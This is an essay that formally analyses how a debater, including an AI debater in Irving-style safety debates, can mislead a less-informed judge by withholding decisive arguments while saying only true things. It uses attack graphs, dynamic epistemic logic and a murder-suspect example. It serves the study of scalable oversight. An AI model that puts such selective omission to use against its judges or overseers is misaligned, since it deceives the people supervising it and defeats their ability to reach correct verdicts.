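# Formal models of strategic information withholding in debate

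## The debate setting and the two formal tools

In AI safety research, debate is a method for getting trustworthy answers from AI systems that know more than the people who supervise them. Two systems argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. The judge decides which system wins, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that false answers will lose because an equally capable opponent will expose them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI.

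A debater can mislead the judge without saying anything false, by withholding an argument that would have changed her verdict. Withholding means knowingly not presenting an argument or piece of evidence one holds, in order to affect the verdict. Two tools from logic help describe it. An attack graph records which arguments count against which others, so we can work out which verdict a given set of arguments supports. Dynamic epistemic logic, the study of how knowledge and belief change when people communicate, is used to track who holds which arguments and what people believe about each other. *Persuasive Argumentation and Epistemic Attitudes* (Proietti and Yuste-Ginel, 2020) combines the two to study persuasion, and is the source of the running example, a murder suspect under questioning.

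### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a limit on human supervision. A person can train a system by demonstrating a task or, if she can't do it herself, can often still judge the result. For example, someone who could never do a backflip can tell whether a robot has done one. But some answers are too complicated for her to judge, and may contain a flaw too subtle for her to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, though its criticism may be mistaken, and so may the reply to that criticism. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until they reach something the human judge can check.

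The simplest version of the game goes like this:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

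Only training requires all five steps. A system in use can stop after the second.

The two debaters may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues stress that neither has to lie, since each chooses what to argue for. In their experiments, however, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, and opposed answers matter most for withholding.

In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt certain of Bali after Bob's first statement and certain of Alaska after Alice's second, so her certainty isn't a reason to stop the debate. The debate ends when a debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement could change the judge's mind.

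Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call an empirical claim, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If it holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own) both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The version of this assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) is that telling the truth is easier than lying. The paper leaves open whether this holds beyond easily checked facts, and whether people can accurately judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception.

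The theoretical support comes from complexity theory. In the formal model, the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means it is a quick mechanical check. If one debater offers a statement x to support answering yes to question q, and H checks it, the debater can establish a yes whenever some x passes, written ∃x H(q, x). Problems of this form make up the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, Alice wins only when she has an x that passes whatever the reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds a quantifier. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This class includes perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length.

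The ∀y in that formula ranges over everything Bob could say, and an optimal Bob never misses a winning reply. The theorem therefore excludes the case where a decisive argument stays out of the debate because the opponent doesn't have it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxed the original framework's assumption that an honest debater could simulate a deterministic AI system for exponentially many steps. Its protocols let an honest debater succeed with polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. Empirical results are mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists earlier work in which debate failed to make judges more accurate and later work in which it succeeded.

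### Why omission is a different problem from falsehood

A debater can only refute a statement the opponent has made. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting the primes up to a very large number x. Alice gives the count up to x and the count up to x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the two halves is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

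An argument that nobody has presented carries no such commitments. Suppose Alice makes five true statements in favour of her answer and withholds a sixth consideration that defeats the answer. Bob can check all five and find no error. As *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* words the assumption, Alice has even taken the easy course, since everything she said is true. To beat her, Bob must present the missing argument himself, so he must already know it or find it in time, and he must want the judge to hear it. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge punish misleading behaviour when the other player reveals it, but this remedy depends on Bob in the same way.

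Silence about a claim that has already been made is less of a problem. In an informal game that Irving and colleagues built, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each player may show her a single pixel. If Alice states the colour of a pixel and Bob does not use his own pixel to prove her wrong, he has in effect conceded. The judge can interpret his silence because she knows exactly which claim he left unanswered. She can infer much less when a player withholds an argument she has never heard of.

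Their main experiment isolates the effect of selection. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two players, both search programs, see an image that is hidden from the judge, a neural network trained to recognize digits from a few scattered pixels. One player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels, six or four in total. Neither can fake a pixel, so the liar can mislead the judge only by choosing which true pixels to reveal.

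| | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on random pixels | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Honest player's win rate, liar names his digit in advance | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Honest player's win rate, liar may adapt his claim as play goes on | 74.4% | 59.7% |

Selective evidence mostly fails when an honest opponent chooses half of the pixels, at least if the liar has to commit to an answer first. The lies that do succeed cluster on the digits 8 and 9, and the judge is especially easy to persuade that a 5 is an 8 or a 4 is a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let players reveal only pixels in the pen strokes. A blank spot where an 8 would have ink proves that a 5 is not an 8, but the honest player had no way to show it. The judge was therefore misled even though every pixel was genuine and the honest player knew the truth and tried to convey it.

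Debates are short because debaters leave things out, so banning omission would not solve the problem. The full reason for an answer is a vast tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues explicitly do not want the debaters to list every relevant consideration about Bali and Alaska. Much omission is therefore harmless, and the worrying omissions are those that change the verdict. Identifying them requires a way to compute a verdict from a set of arguments.

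### Attack graphs and the grounded labelling

The attack graph comes from Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, where Dung calls it an "argumentation framework". It is a pair consisting of a set of arguments AR and a relation, attacks ⊆ AR × AR. If the pair (A, B) belongs to the relation, A attacks B. In a drawing of the graph, the arguments are dots and the attacks are arrows. Dung ignores the internal structure of arguments and lets each argument's role depend only on its relations to the others.

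This model of arguing is crude, since it cannot represent an argument that is only somewhat convincing. But it suits the study of omission very well, because leaving out an argument means deleting a dot and its arrows. If only a subset S of the arguments is kept, the new graph consists of S and the attacks between its members. *An introduction to argumentation semantics* (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin) calls this the restriction of the graph to S.

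A labelling gives a verdict on a graph by marking each argument "in" (accept it), "out" (reject it) or "undecided" (abstain). A labelling is complete if it obeys two rules.

- An argument is in exactly when all the arguments that attack it are out.
- An argument is out exactly when at least one argument that attacks it is in.

Many graphs allow several complete labellings. The grounded labelling is the most cautious of them, the one whose set of in arguments is as small as possible. Every graph has exactly one. Baroni and colleagues explain it as accepting only what one cannot avoid accepting, and for a finite graph they give a procedure for finding it:

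1. Label in every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Label out every argument that an in argument attacks.
3. Label in every remaining argument whose attackers are all out, and go back to step 2.
4. When a round produces no new label, everything left over is undecided.

Dung's own definition gives the same result. A set S defends an argument if S attacks every argument that attacks it, and F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. F(∅) contains just the unattacked arguments, F(F(∅)) adds those that the unattacked ones defend, and so on. In a finite graph the sequence eventually stops growing, and the set it reaches is the set of in arguments.

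Dung gives an example of a graph on which the procedure never gets started. One argument is that Nixon, as a Republican, was not a pacifist, and the other is that Nixon, as a Quaker, was one. The two arguments attack each other, so there is no unattacked argument to label in step 1, and both end up undecided.

### The murder suspect

A murder has taken place in Amsterdam, and a detective is questioning the main suspect, who wants her to accept that he is innocent. He is the debater and she is the judge. Six arguments bear on the matter:

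- **a**: The suspect is innocent.
- **b**: Witnesses saw him near the scene with a bloody knife.
- **c**: The man they saw was his twin brother.
- **d**: It was the suspect, carrying the knife from his job at a nearby butcher's.
- **e**: The butcher had fired him a week earlier.
- **f**: The twin was in Venice that night.

Argument b attacks a. Both c and d attack b, since each explains the sighting away. Argument e attacks d because the firing defeats the story about the job, and f attacks c because Venice defeats the story about the twin. Arguments c and d also attack each other, because the man with the knife cannot have been both the twin and the suspect. This last pair of attacks is an addition to Proietti and Yuste-Ginel's example. The suspect holds all six arguments, and the detective holds at least a and b.

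If she has only the arguments a and b, then b is in because nothing attacks it, and a is out because b attacks it. She therefore rejects the claim of innocence.

The pooled graph is the attack graph of all the arguments that the participants hold between them. The suspect holds all six arguments, so the pooled graph contains all six. Nothing attacks e or f, so both are in. Because e attacks d and f attacks c, both d and c are out. They are b's only attackers, so b is in, which puts a out again.

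So the detective reaches the same verdict knowing almost nothing as she would knowing everything. With an amount of information between these extremes, the verdict can differ. If she knew only a, b and c, then c would be in, b out and a in. Because more information does not move the labels steadily in one direction, the suspect can gain from telling a partial story. The best partial story for him depends on what she already knows.

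These calculations assume that a participant sees every attack between the arguments she holds. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel acknowledge that this makes their participants ideal reasoners. If the detective has heard both arguments, she always notices that being fired from the butcher's undermines the story about the butcher's knife. Any difference between her verdict and the suspect's own assessment must therefore come from a difference in the arguments they hold. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of omission, though real judges often miss such connections.

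Choosing the grounded labelling is also a substantive decision. Consider the four arguments a, b, c and d without e and f. The two alibis attack each other and every argument is attacked, so the grounded labelling leaves all four undecided. Baroni and colleagues discuss a graph of this shape. A less cautious reader would reason that one of the alibis must hold and that either one defeats b, so a is in. Preferred labellings, which make the set of in arguments as large as possible, give that result. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel instead collect all the labels that an argument receives across the complete labellings. Here a would be in on some and undecided on another, a status they call weak acceptance. Under the grounded labelling, a detective who hears both alibis from a suspect suspends judgment, which seems closer to how an interrogation would go. The choice makes no difference for the graph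 of a and b or for the pooled graph, since each has only one complete labelling.

### Possible worlds and announcements

The labels determine what follows from a set of arguments, but they don't represent what the suspect thinks the detective knows, such as whether she has already spoken to the butcher. He has to choose his words based on those beliefs.

Epistemic logic represents this kind of uncertainty with possible worlds, or ways things might be. Each participant has an accessibility relation, which can be pictured as a set of arrows between worlds. If one of the suspect's arrows goes from world w to world v, then in w, as far as he can tell, v might be the actual world. He believes something in w if it is true in every world that his arrows from w reach. In Proietti and Yuste-Ginel's models, the attacks are the same in every world, but each participant's awareness set, the set of arguments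 they have in mind, varies from world to world.

A simple model has two worlds, and the suspect holds all six arguments in both. In the first, the actual world, the detective has been to the butcher's and holds a, b and e. In the second, she holds only a and b. If the suspect cannot tell which world is actual, his arrows run from each world to both. He then believes that she holds b, because she does in both worlds, but he has no settled belief about e. If he instead feels sure she has not been to the butcher's, his only arrow from each world leads to the second. He then wrongly believes that she lacks e, because the actual world is not among those he considers. To model knowledge rather than belief, logicians require every world to have an arrow to itself, which rules out such mistakes. A full model would also have arrows for the detective.

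The "dynamic" in dynamic epistemic logic refers to events that turn one such picture into another. In the textbook case, someone publicly announces a fact, and the worlds in which it is false disappear. In Proietti and Yuste-Ginel's logic, by contrast, announcing an argument leaves all the worlds and arrows in place. If the speaker holds the argument, the announcement adds it to every participant's awareness set in every world. They define this kind of announcement for a single speaker. The summary in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) extends it to any participant, which a contest between two debaters requires.

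Suppose the suspect announces d, the story about his job. The detective then holds a, b, d and e in the first world, and a, b and d in the second. The suspect learns nothing about whether she holds e. Each world has a new graph to label, and the results differ: in the first, e puts d out and a stays out, while in the second d is in, b is out and a is in. Her awareness sets are the same as if he had never held the arguments he did not announce.

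## What counts as withholding

The detective's awareness set doesn't show why she lacks an argument. She may lack f, the twin's trip to Venice, because the suspect kept quiet about it on purpose, because he had never heard of it, or because she ended the interview too early. A definition of withholding therefore has to refer to what the suspect knew and what he was trying to do.

### Lies, bullshit and half-truths

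Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* distinguishes three kinds of dishonesty. A liar says something they know to be untrue. A bullshitter, in a sense taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, says something without knowing whether it is true. A deceiver, in Caminada's narrow use of the word, gives correct information and expects the hearer to draw an incorrect conclusion. For example, someone who wants a friend to visit for the weekend truthfully tells him that the newspaper predicts good weather, while knowing that the newspaper's forecasts are poor and that the much more reliable television forecast is for rain.

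In classical logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion, so a hearer who lacks a premise may miss some conclusions but won't draw wrong ones. In everyday reasoning, new information can overturn a conclusion. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety can fly, and will take this back on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. If the speaker doesn't mention that Tweety is a penguin, the hearer is left with a false belief. New information can also overturn conclusions in the grounded labelling, which is why leaving out f can reverse the detective's verdict.

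*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) defines these categories in a logic of belief, intention and communication. In the table, Bₛ p means that the speaker believes p, Bₕ p that the hearer believes p, Iₛ p that the speaker intends p, and C p that the speaker communicates p to the hearer.

| | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | C p ∧ Bₛ ¬p ∧ Iₛ Bₕ p | The speaker says p, believes it false, and wants the hearer to believe it |
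| Bullshit | C p ∧ ¬Bₛ p ∧ ¬Bₛ ¬p | The speaker says p and has no belief either way |
| Withholding | ¬C p ∧ Bₛ p ∧ Iₛ ¬Bₕ p | The speaker believes p, does not say it, and wants the hearer not to believe it |

They also define a half-truth, which is close to Caminada's deception. John wants to marry Mary and tells her, truthfully, that he has a permanent position at a company. He expects her to conclude that he will have a stable income. He believes he won't, because the company is nearly bankrupt, but he doesn't tell her that. In general, the speaker says p, which he believes is true, and expects the hearer to conclude q from it. He believes q is false but wants her to believe it.

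These categories overlap. Sakama and colleagues prove that every half-truth involves withholding. John, for example, withholds the fact that his income won't be stable. Every lie also involves withholding, because someone who lies that p keeps back their belief that p is false. A speaker who withholds information may therefore also be lying, but the case that matters most for debate is withholding without a lie.

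The logic treats every logical truth as something everyone already believes and communicates, so nobody can withhold one. But a debater might well win by withholding a step in a proof. Awareness sets avoid this problem by treating an argument as something a participant may not have thought of.

Sakama and colleagues also rank the categories by the speaker's conduct. They advise an agent never to lie, bullshit or merely withhold if a half-truth would achieve its goal, because a half-truth at least consists of something the speaker believes. But a judge who reaches the wrong verdict through a half-truth is no better off than one who reaches it through a lie, and the half-truth may be harder to detect.

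Debaters have a particular reason to choose half-truths. Caminada compares a financial adviser who earns commission on certain products with one who charges by the hour. The adviser on commission wants the client to believe something specific and so is tempted to lie or deceive, while the hourly adviser only needs to seem knowledgeable and so is tempted to bullshit. A debater who wins only if the judge picks a specific answer is in the same position as the adviser on commission.

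### Whether withholding needs intent

The philosopher Thomas Carson, whom Sakama and colleagues cite, defines withholding as failing to offer information that would help someone gain true beliefs or correct false ones. This definition doesn't mention motive, so it fits both a job applicant who says nothing about a criminal record and anyone who leaves out something useful because time ran out. Sakama and colleagues narrow it by requiring that the speaker want the hearer not to believe the missing information.

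That is still weaker than an intent to deceive. If you don't tell a robber where your valuables are, you want him to remain ignorant, but you needn't want him to believe anything false. An innocent suspect might hide the twin's trip to Venice for fear that it will get him wrongly convicted. He is trying to affect the verdict, so he is withholding, even though he believes the verdict he wants is the true one. Withholding in debate therefore requires knowledge and a purpose, but the purpose need not be to create a false belief.

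A debater can withhold an argument and still fail to change anything, for instance because the judge already had it. An attempt to deceive can also fail. Sakama and colleagues follow the philosopher James Mahon in saying that someone has deceived a hearer only when the hearer ends up with a false belief.

### Sakama's debate games

*Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) studies dishonesty in a two-player contest where players may use false or inaccurate arguments to win. Each player has a private attack graph and revises it when the opponent presents a new argument. *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama, 2013) rebuilds the game with if-then rules, which give each argument visible premises and a conclusion.

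In the 2013 version, a player keeps two sets of rules, one for their own beliefs and one for the rules the opponent has used. When the opponent presents an argument, the player adds its rules to the second set. The player then gives up any of their own beliefs that relied on the absence of something the new argument establishes, unless they can defeat that argument. Each claim after the first must defeat an earlier claim by the opponent, and a player who cannot reply loses.

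Sakama's example is a trial:

1. The prosecutor says that the accused is guilty because he had a motive.
2. The defence replies that there is no evidence.
3. The prosecutor produces an eyewitness.
4. The defence says that it was dark, so the witness is not credible.
5. The prosecutor says that the witness saw the accused by the light of the victim's apartment.

The prosecutor knows that the light was broken, but has no honest reply left. Sakama assesses claims like this one by comparing them with the answer sets of the player's rules. An answer set is, roughly, a coherent set of conclusions that the rules support, and a set of rules can have several. For the comparison, the player's own rules stay fixed and may be combined with some of the opponent's.

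- **Credible**: The conclusion holds in every answer set, for the reasons the player gave.
- **Misleading**: The conclusion holds in every answer set, but for other reasons.
- **Incredible**: The conclusion holds in some answer sets and not in others.
- **Incorrect**: The conclusion holds in no answer set, but is consistent with at least one.
- **False**: The conclusion contradicts every answer set.

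The claim about the light is incorrect. The prosecutor's rules don't support the conclusion that it was light, although the prosecutor has no belief that it was dark. A player is honest if all their claims are credible. Sakama's "misleading" claims are different from misleading omissions.

All five grades apply to claims a player has made. A player who makes three credible claims and keeps quiet about a fourth fact is therefore honest by this definition, even if that fact would have decided the debate.

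The same gap makes omissions harder to detect than false claims. Sakama argues that a player can detect an opponent's dishonest arguments, and a claim can be tested. If the defence knows that the light was broken, it can refute the prosecutor's claim without knowing what the prosecutor believed. It can also check the claim against the prosecutor's earlier ones. An omission leaves nothing to refute, so to accuse the prosecutor of hiding a fact, the defence needs some reason to think that the prosecutor knew it, unless the silence itself is informative.

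Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, give each participant a prediction of the other's attack graph. In their example, Alice wants Bob to apply to Professor Charlie's laboratory. She tells him that Charlie is generous but not that Charlie is strict, which Bob would dislike. If Bob knows that Alice knows Charlie is strict, he can accuse her of hiding it, and she must answer with a counterargument. Formally, an argument is suspicious to Bob if it is not labelled "in" (accepted) in his prediction of Alice's graph.

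Takahashi and Yokohama prove that an honest speaker can always answer such an accusation honestly, but a dishonest speaker may be able to answer it too. In one of their scenarios, the persuader presents three arguments, two of which she does not accept herself, and still clears every suspicion. They also assume that Bob never predicts that Alice has an argument she lacks, so their model leaves out false accusations.

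One of Sakama's results is that an honest player who starts with all of the opponent's beliefs and more wins. A well-informed player may still need dishonesty to win a claim that their own beliefs don't support, because an honest player can't make such a claim. The murder suspect has all of the detective's beliefs and more, but he wants a verdict of innocence, which is rejected in his own graph, so his extra information gives him no honest way to get it.

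### Misleading omissions on the attack graph

Since a debater can do harm with credible claims alone, a test for harmful omission has to look at the verdict. Let J be the set of arguments the judge holds before the debater speaks, R the set the debater reveals, and P the set of arguments in the pooled graph. Let V(S) be the label that the debater's answer receives in the grounded labelling of the graph restricted to S. Withholding is a misleading omission when

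V(J ∪ R) ≠ V(P).

In Caminada's similar account of deception, the speaker gives the hearer a subset of the speaker's own arguments, chosen so that some argument changes to a label the speaker does not accept. Caminada compares the hearer's verdict with the one from the speaker's own graph, while the definition above uses the pooled graph. For the murder suspect, the two graphs are the same.

Suppose that the detective starts with a and b. The pooled verdict on a, the claim of innocence, is out.

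| The suspect reveals | Her label for a | Misleading omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | out | No |
| c (the twin) | in | Yes |
| c and d (the twin and the butcher's job) | undecided | Yes |
| c and f (the twin, and Venice) | out | No |
| c, d, e and f | out | No |

There are sixteen selections from c, d, e and f, counting silence. Under six of them a is in, under one it is undecided, and under nine it is out. The undecided case counts as misleading because the detective should have rejected the claim, and a guilty suspect may only need the detective to suspend judgment.

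Saying nothing misleads her less than revealing only c, even though it withholds four arguments instead of three. The number of withheld arguments is therefore a poor measure of the harm.

Whether c is true depends on how he words it. He knows that his twin was in Venice, so c is out on his own graph. If he says "the man they saw was my twin", he asserts something he disbelieves, which is a lie. If he says "I have an identical twin", he tells the truth and lets her draw the conclusion. The attack graph has the same node for both, so although it can show that omitting f misled her, it can't show whether he also lied.

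The same graph also allows a misleading omission in which the suspect fully accepts what he says. Suppose the detective has already heard both alibis from his friends, so she holds a, b, c and d and is undecided about all of them. The suspect now admits e, that the butcher fired him a week earlier. This puts d out. Since d was the rival of c, c is now in, so b is out and a is in. The suspect's admission is true and seems damaging, but it wins him the verdict because he withheld f.

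Takahashi and Yokohama's definition of dishonesty does not cover this case. They count an argument as dishonest if it is not in on the speaker's own graph, but e is in. Their definition also covers harmless attempts to mislead. If the detective already knows about the firing and the suspect tells her d, he is dishonest by their standard, but she still rejects the claim of innocence. Their test is useful for judging a statement, but we have to compare verdicts to find out whether the selection of statements misled the judge.

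### Ignorance, word limits and relevance

If the suspect has never heard about the trip to Venice, he can't withhold it. If nobody else knows about it either, f is also missing from the pooled graph. In that graph e puts d out, but nothing defeats c, so a is in. When he tells the detective about his twin, she reaches the pooled verdict and there is no misleading omission. A debater that cannot see a flaw in its own answer is ignorant in the same way. If a prosecutor knows f and doesn't mention it, the detective reaches the wrong verdict, but the suspect has still withheld nothing.

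A word limit can produce a wrong verdict even when the debater wants to be fair. Suppose the detective has heard both alibis and the suspect is allowed one more argument. If he reveals e, the twin alibi survives, and if he reveals f, the butcher alibi survives. Either way, a is in. If he says nothing, she stays undecided. She would reach the pooled verdict only if he revealed both e and f, which the limit forbids.

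This case also shows why intent is difficult to drop from the definition. A fair suspect with room for one argument and a manipulative suspect with unlimited time might both reveal e and stop, producing identical transcripts. One way to tell them apart is to lift the limit and see whether the suspect goes on to mention f.

Debaters also leave out irrelevant information, as good communication requires. Under the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, speakers should be relevant and give as much information as the exchange needs, but no more. Sakama and colleagues say that withholding and half-truths break the rule about giving enough. An omission that leaves the verdict unchanged needn't break it. However, relevance depends on what else the judge has heard. The twin's trip to Venice has no bearing on the verdict while nobody has mentioned him, but it decides the case once the suspect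 says c. A debater therefore can't settle in advance which arguments are safe to leave out.

### The pooled verdict and the truth

The main limitation of this definition is that the pooled verdict can be wrong, because it is based only on what the participants hold. Suppose the murder suspect is innocent and the witnesses mistook a stranger for him, but nobody has an argument that shows this. The pooled verdict is still against his innocence. If he withholds f and persuades the detective that the man they saw was his twin, she correctly believes he is innocent, but his omission still counts as misleading under the definition.

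More information can also move someone away from the better-supported view. In an example from Caminada, Alex thinks that a bank is about to fail because of its mortgage investments. Charles also knows about the investments, but he has heard the finance minister promise a rescue, so he thinks the bank will survive. Bob knows all this and that the state can't afford the rescue. Alex and Bob agree that the bank will fail, and the pooled graph supports them. Caminada nevertheless counts Charles as more knowledgeable than Alex, because Charles has considered an argument that Alex hasn't heard. Evidence of another source of money could defeat Bob's position in the same way.

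For many questions, the pooled verdict is the best available standard. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS* gives the example of climate change forecasts, whose truth may only become clear decades later. Until then, Caminada argues, we can check whether a position is well-informed but not whether it is true. In experiments with known answers, such as Irving and colleagues' debates about handwritten digits, researchers can compare the judge's verdict with the one she would give on all the evidence, and then compare that second verdict with the correct answer. The first comparison measures the effect of omission, and the second measures errors that full disclosure would not have fixed.

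## What a debater knows about what the judge knows

An observer has to see every argument that the participants hold to test for a misleading omission. The suspect knows only his own six arguments. He has to guess whether the detective has heard about Venice, and the twin alibi fails if she has. Yuste-Ginel and Proietti describe the same dependence in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Abstract Argumentation*, where suspects use an alibi only if they believe that the detective won't easily find a counterargument. A debater's judge model consists of the debater's beliefs about which arguments the judge already holds.

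### A logic of who holds which argument

Proietti and Yuste-Ginel took their worlds, arrows and awareness sets from the logic in *Building an Epistemic Logic for Argumentation* (2012). In that paper, Schwarzentruber, Vesic and Rienstra wanted to describe debaters who avoid an easily attacked argument unless they believe they can defend it. Their model starts with one large attack graph that contains every argument relevant to a topic, such as whether to build nuclear power plants. Each participant is usually aware of only part of the graph.

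The suspect is participant 1 and the detective is participant 2. The formula owns₂(e) means that the detective is aware of e, and B₁φ means that the suspect believes φ. Since φ can itself be about a belief, belief operators can be nested. For example, B₁B₂ owns₁(e) means that the suspect believes that the detective believes that the suspect is aware of e.

Schwarzentruber and colleagues use the standard requirements for belief. Every world has at least one outgoing arrow for each participant, so nobody believes a contradiction. Participants are also right about their own beliefs. Someone who believes φ believes that she does, and someone who doesn't believe φ believes that she doesn't.

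### The suspect's judge model

The suspect doesn't know whether the detective has spoken to the butcher, in which case she holds e, or whether she has found out about Venice, in which case she holds f. That makes four possible worlds, and he holds all six arguments in each.

| World | The detective holds | What she has found out |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | a, b | Only what the witnesses saw |
| w2 (actual) | a, b, e | The butcher fired him |
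| w3 | a, b, f | The twin was in Venice |
| w4 | a, b, e, f | Both |

If he has no idea what she has found out, his arrows lead from every world to all four. In all four worlds she holds b and lacks both alibis, so he believes this, but he has no opinion about e or f. He can't be wrong about what she holds, since the actual world is among those he considers.

Suppose instead that he is convinced the butcher has not talked to the police. His arrows from every world now lead only to w1 and w3. In w2, the actual world, he has these two beliefs:

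- B₁ ¬owns₂(c): he believes that she is unaware of the twin alibi, which is true.
- B₁ ¬owns₂(e): he believes that she is unaware of the firing, which is false.

The suspect is still unsure about f. These beliefs are about which arguments the detective holds. To describe his beliefs about her beliefs, we also need her arrows, which must lead to new worlds. We give each of the four worlds a companion in which the detective holds the same arguments as before and the suspect holds exactly those arguments too. Her arrow from each of the four worlds leads to its companion, and both participants' arrows from a companion lead back to that companion. In effect, she assumes that he knows whatever she knows and nothing more.

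The suspect now has second-order beliefs, one true and one false:

- B₁B₂ ¬owns₁(c): he believes she thinks he is unaware of the twin alibi. She does think so.
- B₁B₂ ¬owns₁(e): he believes she thinks he is unaware of the firing. In fact she has heard about it from the butcher and takes it for granted that he knows, so B₂ owns₁(e) is true.

The second mistake follows from his earlier one. He thinks she has never heard of the firing, and in this logic, someone who has never heard of an argument believes that nobody else has it.

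### Two conditions on awareness

This comes from two conditions that Schwarzentruber and colleagues impose on every model. Under the *introspection condition*, a participant's arrows lead only to worlds where that participant has the same awareness set. This gives owns₂(x) → B₂ owns₂(x) and ¬owns₂(x) → B₂ ¬owns₂(x). The detective can't doubt whether she holds e, so none of her arrows can connect two of the worlds in the table.

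The *containment condition* concerns other people. If the detective's arrow leads from w to u, then everything the suspect holds in u must be among the things she holds in w. The corresponding formula is

¬owns₂(x) → B₂ ¬owns₁(x).

Her arrow from w2 therefore can't lead back to w2, because the suspect holds c, d and f there and she doesn't, which is why she needed the companion worlds. The condition is easy to break by accident. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel draw the murder case with three worlds and require every world to have an outgoing arrow for each participant. In one of their worlds the detective holds only a and b, so her arrow must lead to a world where she still holds only a and b and the suspect holds nothing beyond them. Their drawing has no such world, and adding one fixes it.

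The containment condition makes sense because the detective can't suspect that someone has a particular argument if she has never thought of that argument herself. For example, to wonder whether the suspect knows about his twin's trip to Venice, she must have thought of the trip.

In a possible-worlds model, someone who considers no world where φ is true believes that φ is false. A detective who has never thought of the trip would normally have no opinion on whether the suspect knows about it. The model cannot represent this lack of opinion, so it treats the detective as firmly believing that the suspect doesn't know.

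### Why the judge cannot suspect the debater

Suppose the suspect has just told the detective about his twin, and is keeping quiet about Venice. She now holds a, b, c and e. To suspect him of withholding f, she would have to consider it possible that he holds f. But she can't:

1. She does not hold f.
2. In any world she considers possible, the suspect holds only arguments that she holds, by the containment condition.
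3. So he lacks f in every world she considers possible.
4. Nobody can withhold an argument he lacks, so she believes that he is not withholding f.

The same reasoning applies to every argument she lacks, so in each world she considers possible, the suspect's arguments are a subset of hers. Their pooled graph is then her own graph, and she believes that her verdict is the pooled verdict. In this case, she accepts his innocence and is certain that full disclosure would not change her mind, but f would reverse the verdict.

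Talking longer doesn't help because, as Proietti and Yuste-Ginel point out, an announcement adds the same argument to everyone's awareness set and so leaves both conditions in place. If the suspect later reveals d as well, the detective learns that he had d but again believes he has nothing further, and the same happens after every later revelation.

In this logic, the judge can suspect the debater of withholding an argument only if she already holds it. If she has been to the butcher's, she can notice that he avoids mentioning the firing. But leaving out e can't mislead her about the verdict, because e is already in her graph, and the same is true of any other omission she can suspect. Similarly, Takahashi and Yokohama's Bob could accuse Alice of hiding that Professor Charlie was strict because he already knew about it.

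The suspect can work all this out. The containment condition holds in every world, so he believes that it applies to the detective, and it follows that

B₁ ¬owns₂(f) → B₁B₂ ¬owns₁(f).

If he is confident that she hasn't heard about Venice, he is automatically confident that she doesn't suspect him of hiding it. A real suspect might be sure that she knows nothing about the trip and still worry that she finds his story too convenient.

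### Less informed participants and knowledge

So far the detective has had beliefs, which can be false. We could try to avoid the problem by giving her knowledge instead, with an arrow from each world to itself.

Proietti and Yuste-Ginel prove that her arrow cannot lead from the actual world to itself if anyone holds an argument she lacks. Suppose the suspect holds f in the actual world and she does not. If her arrow led from that world to itself, the containment condition would require her to hold everything he holds there, including f, which contradicts the assumption.

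The proof shows that the less informed participant's beliefs can't all be true, and that she has at least one false belief for each argument the other participant holds and she lacks. They read the result as showing that she cannot have any knowledge of the situation, which is slightly too strong as a description of her beliefs. In w2, the detective correctly believes that the suspect holds a, b and e, but she is wrong about c, d and f.

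The proposition implies that both participants can have knowledge only if each holds everything the other holds. Their awareness sets would then be identical, and neither would have anything to hide from the other. The suspect can have knowledge while the detective has only beliefs, because he is better informed. If she had found a witness he had never thought of, he too would have only beliefs.

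### The judge in an AI debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for cases where the AI systems know more than the person supervising them, and that person normally knows it. The judge therefore starts out believing, correctly, that both debaters have considerations she has never thought of, which is a belief this logic rules out.

The judge believes she is at least as well informed as the experts she is judging. The claim that the debater holds an argument she lacks is a long disjunction: he holds c and she doesn't, or he holds d and she doesn't, and so on through every argument in the large graph. Each part is false in every world she considers possible, so she believes the whole disjunction is false.

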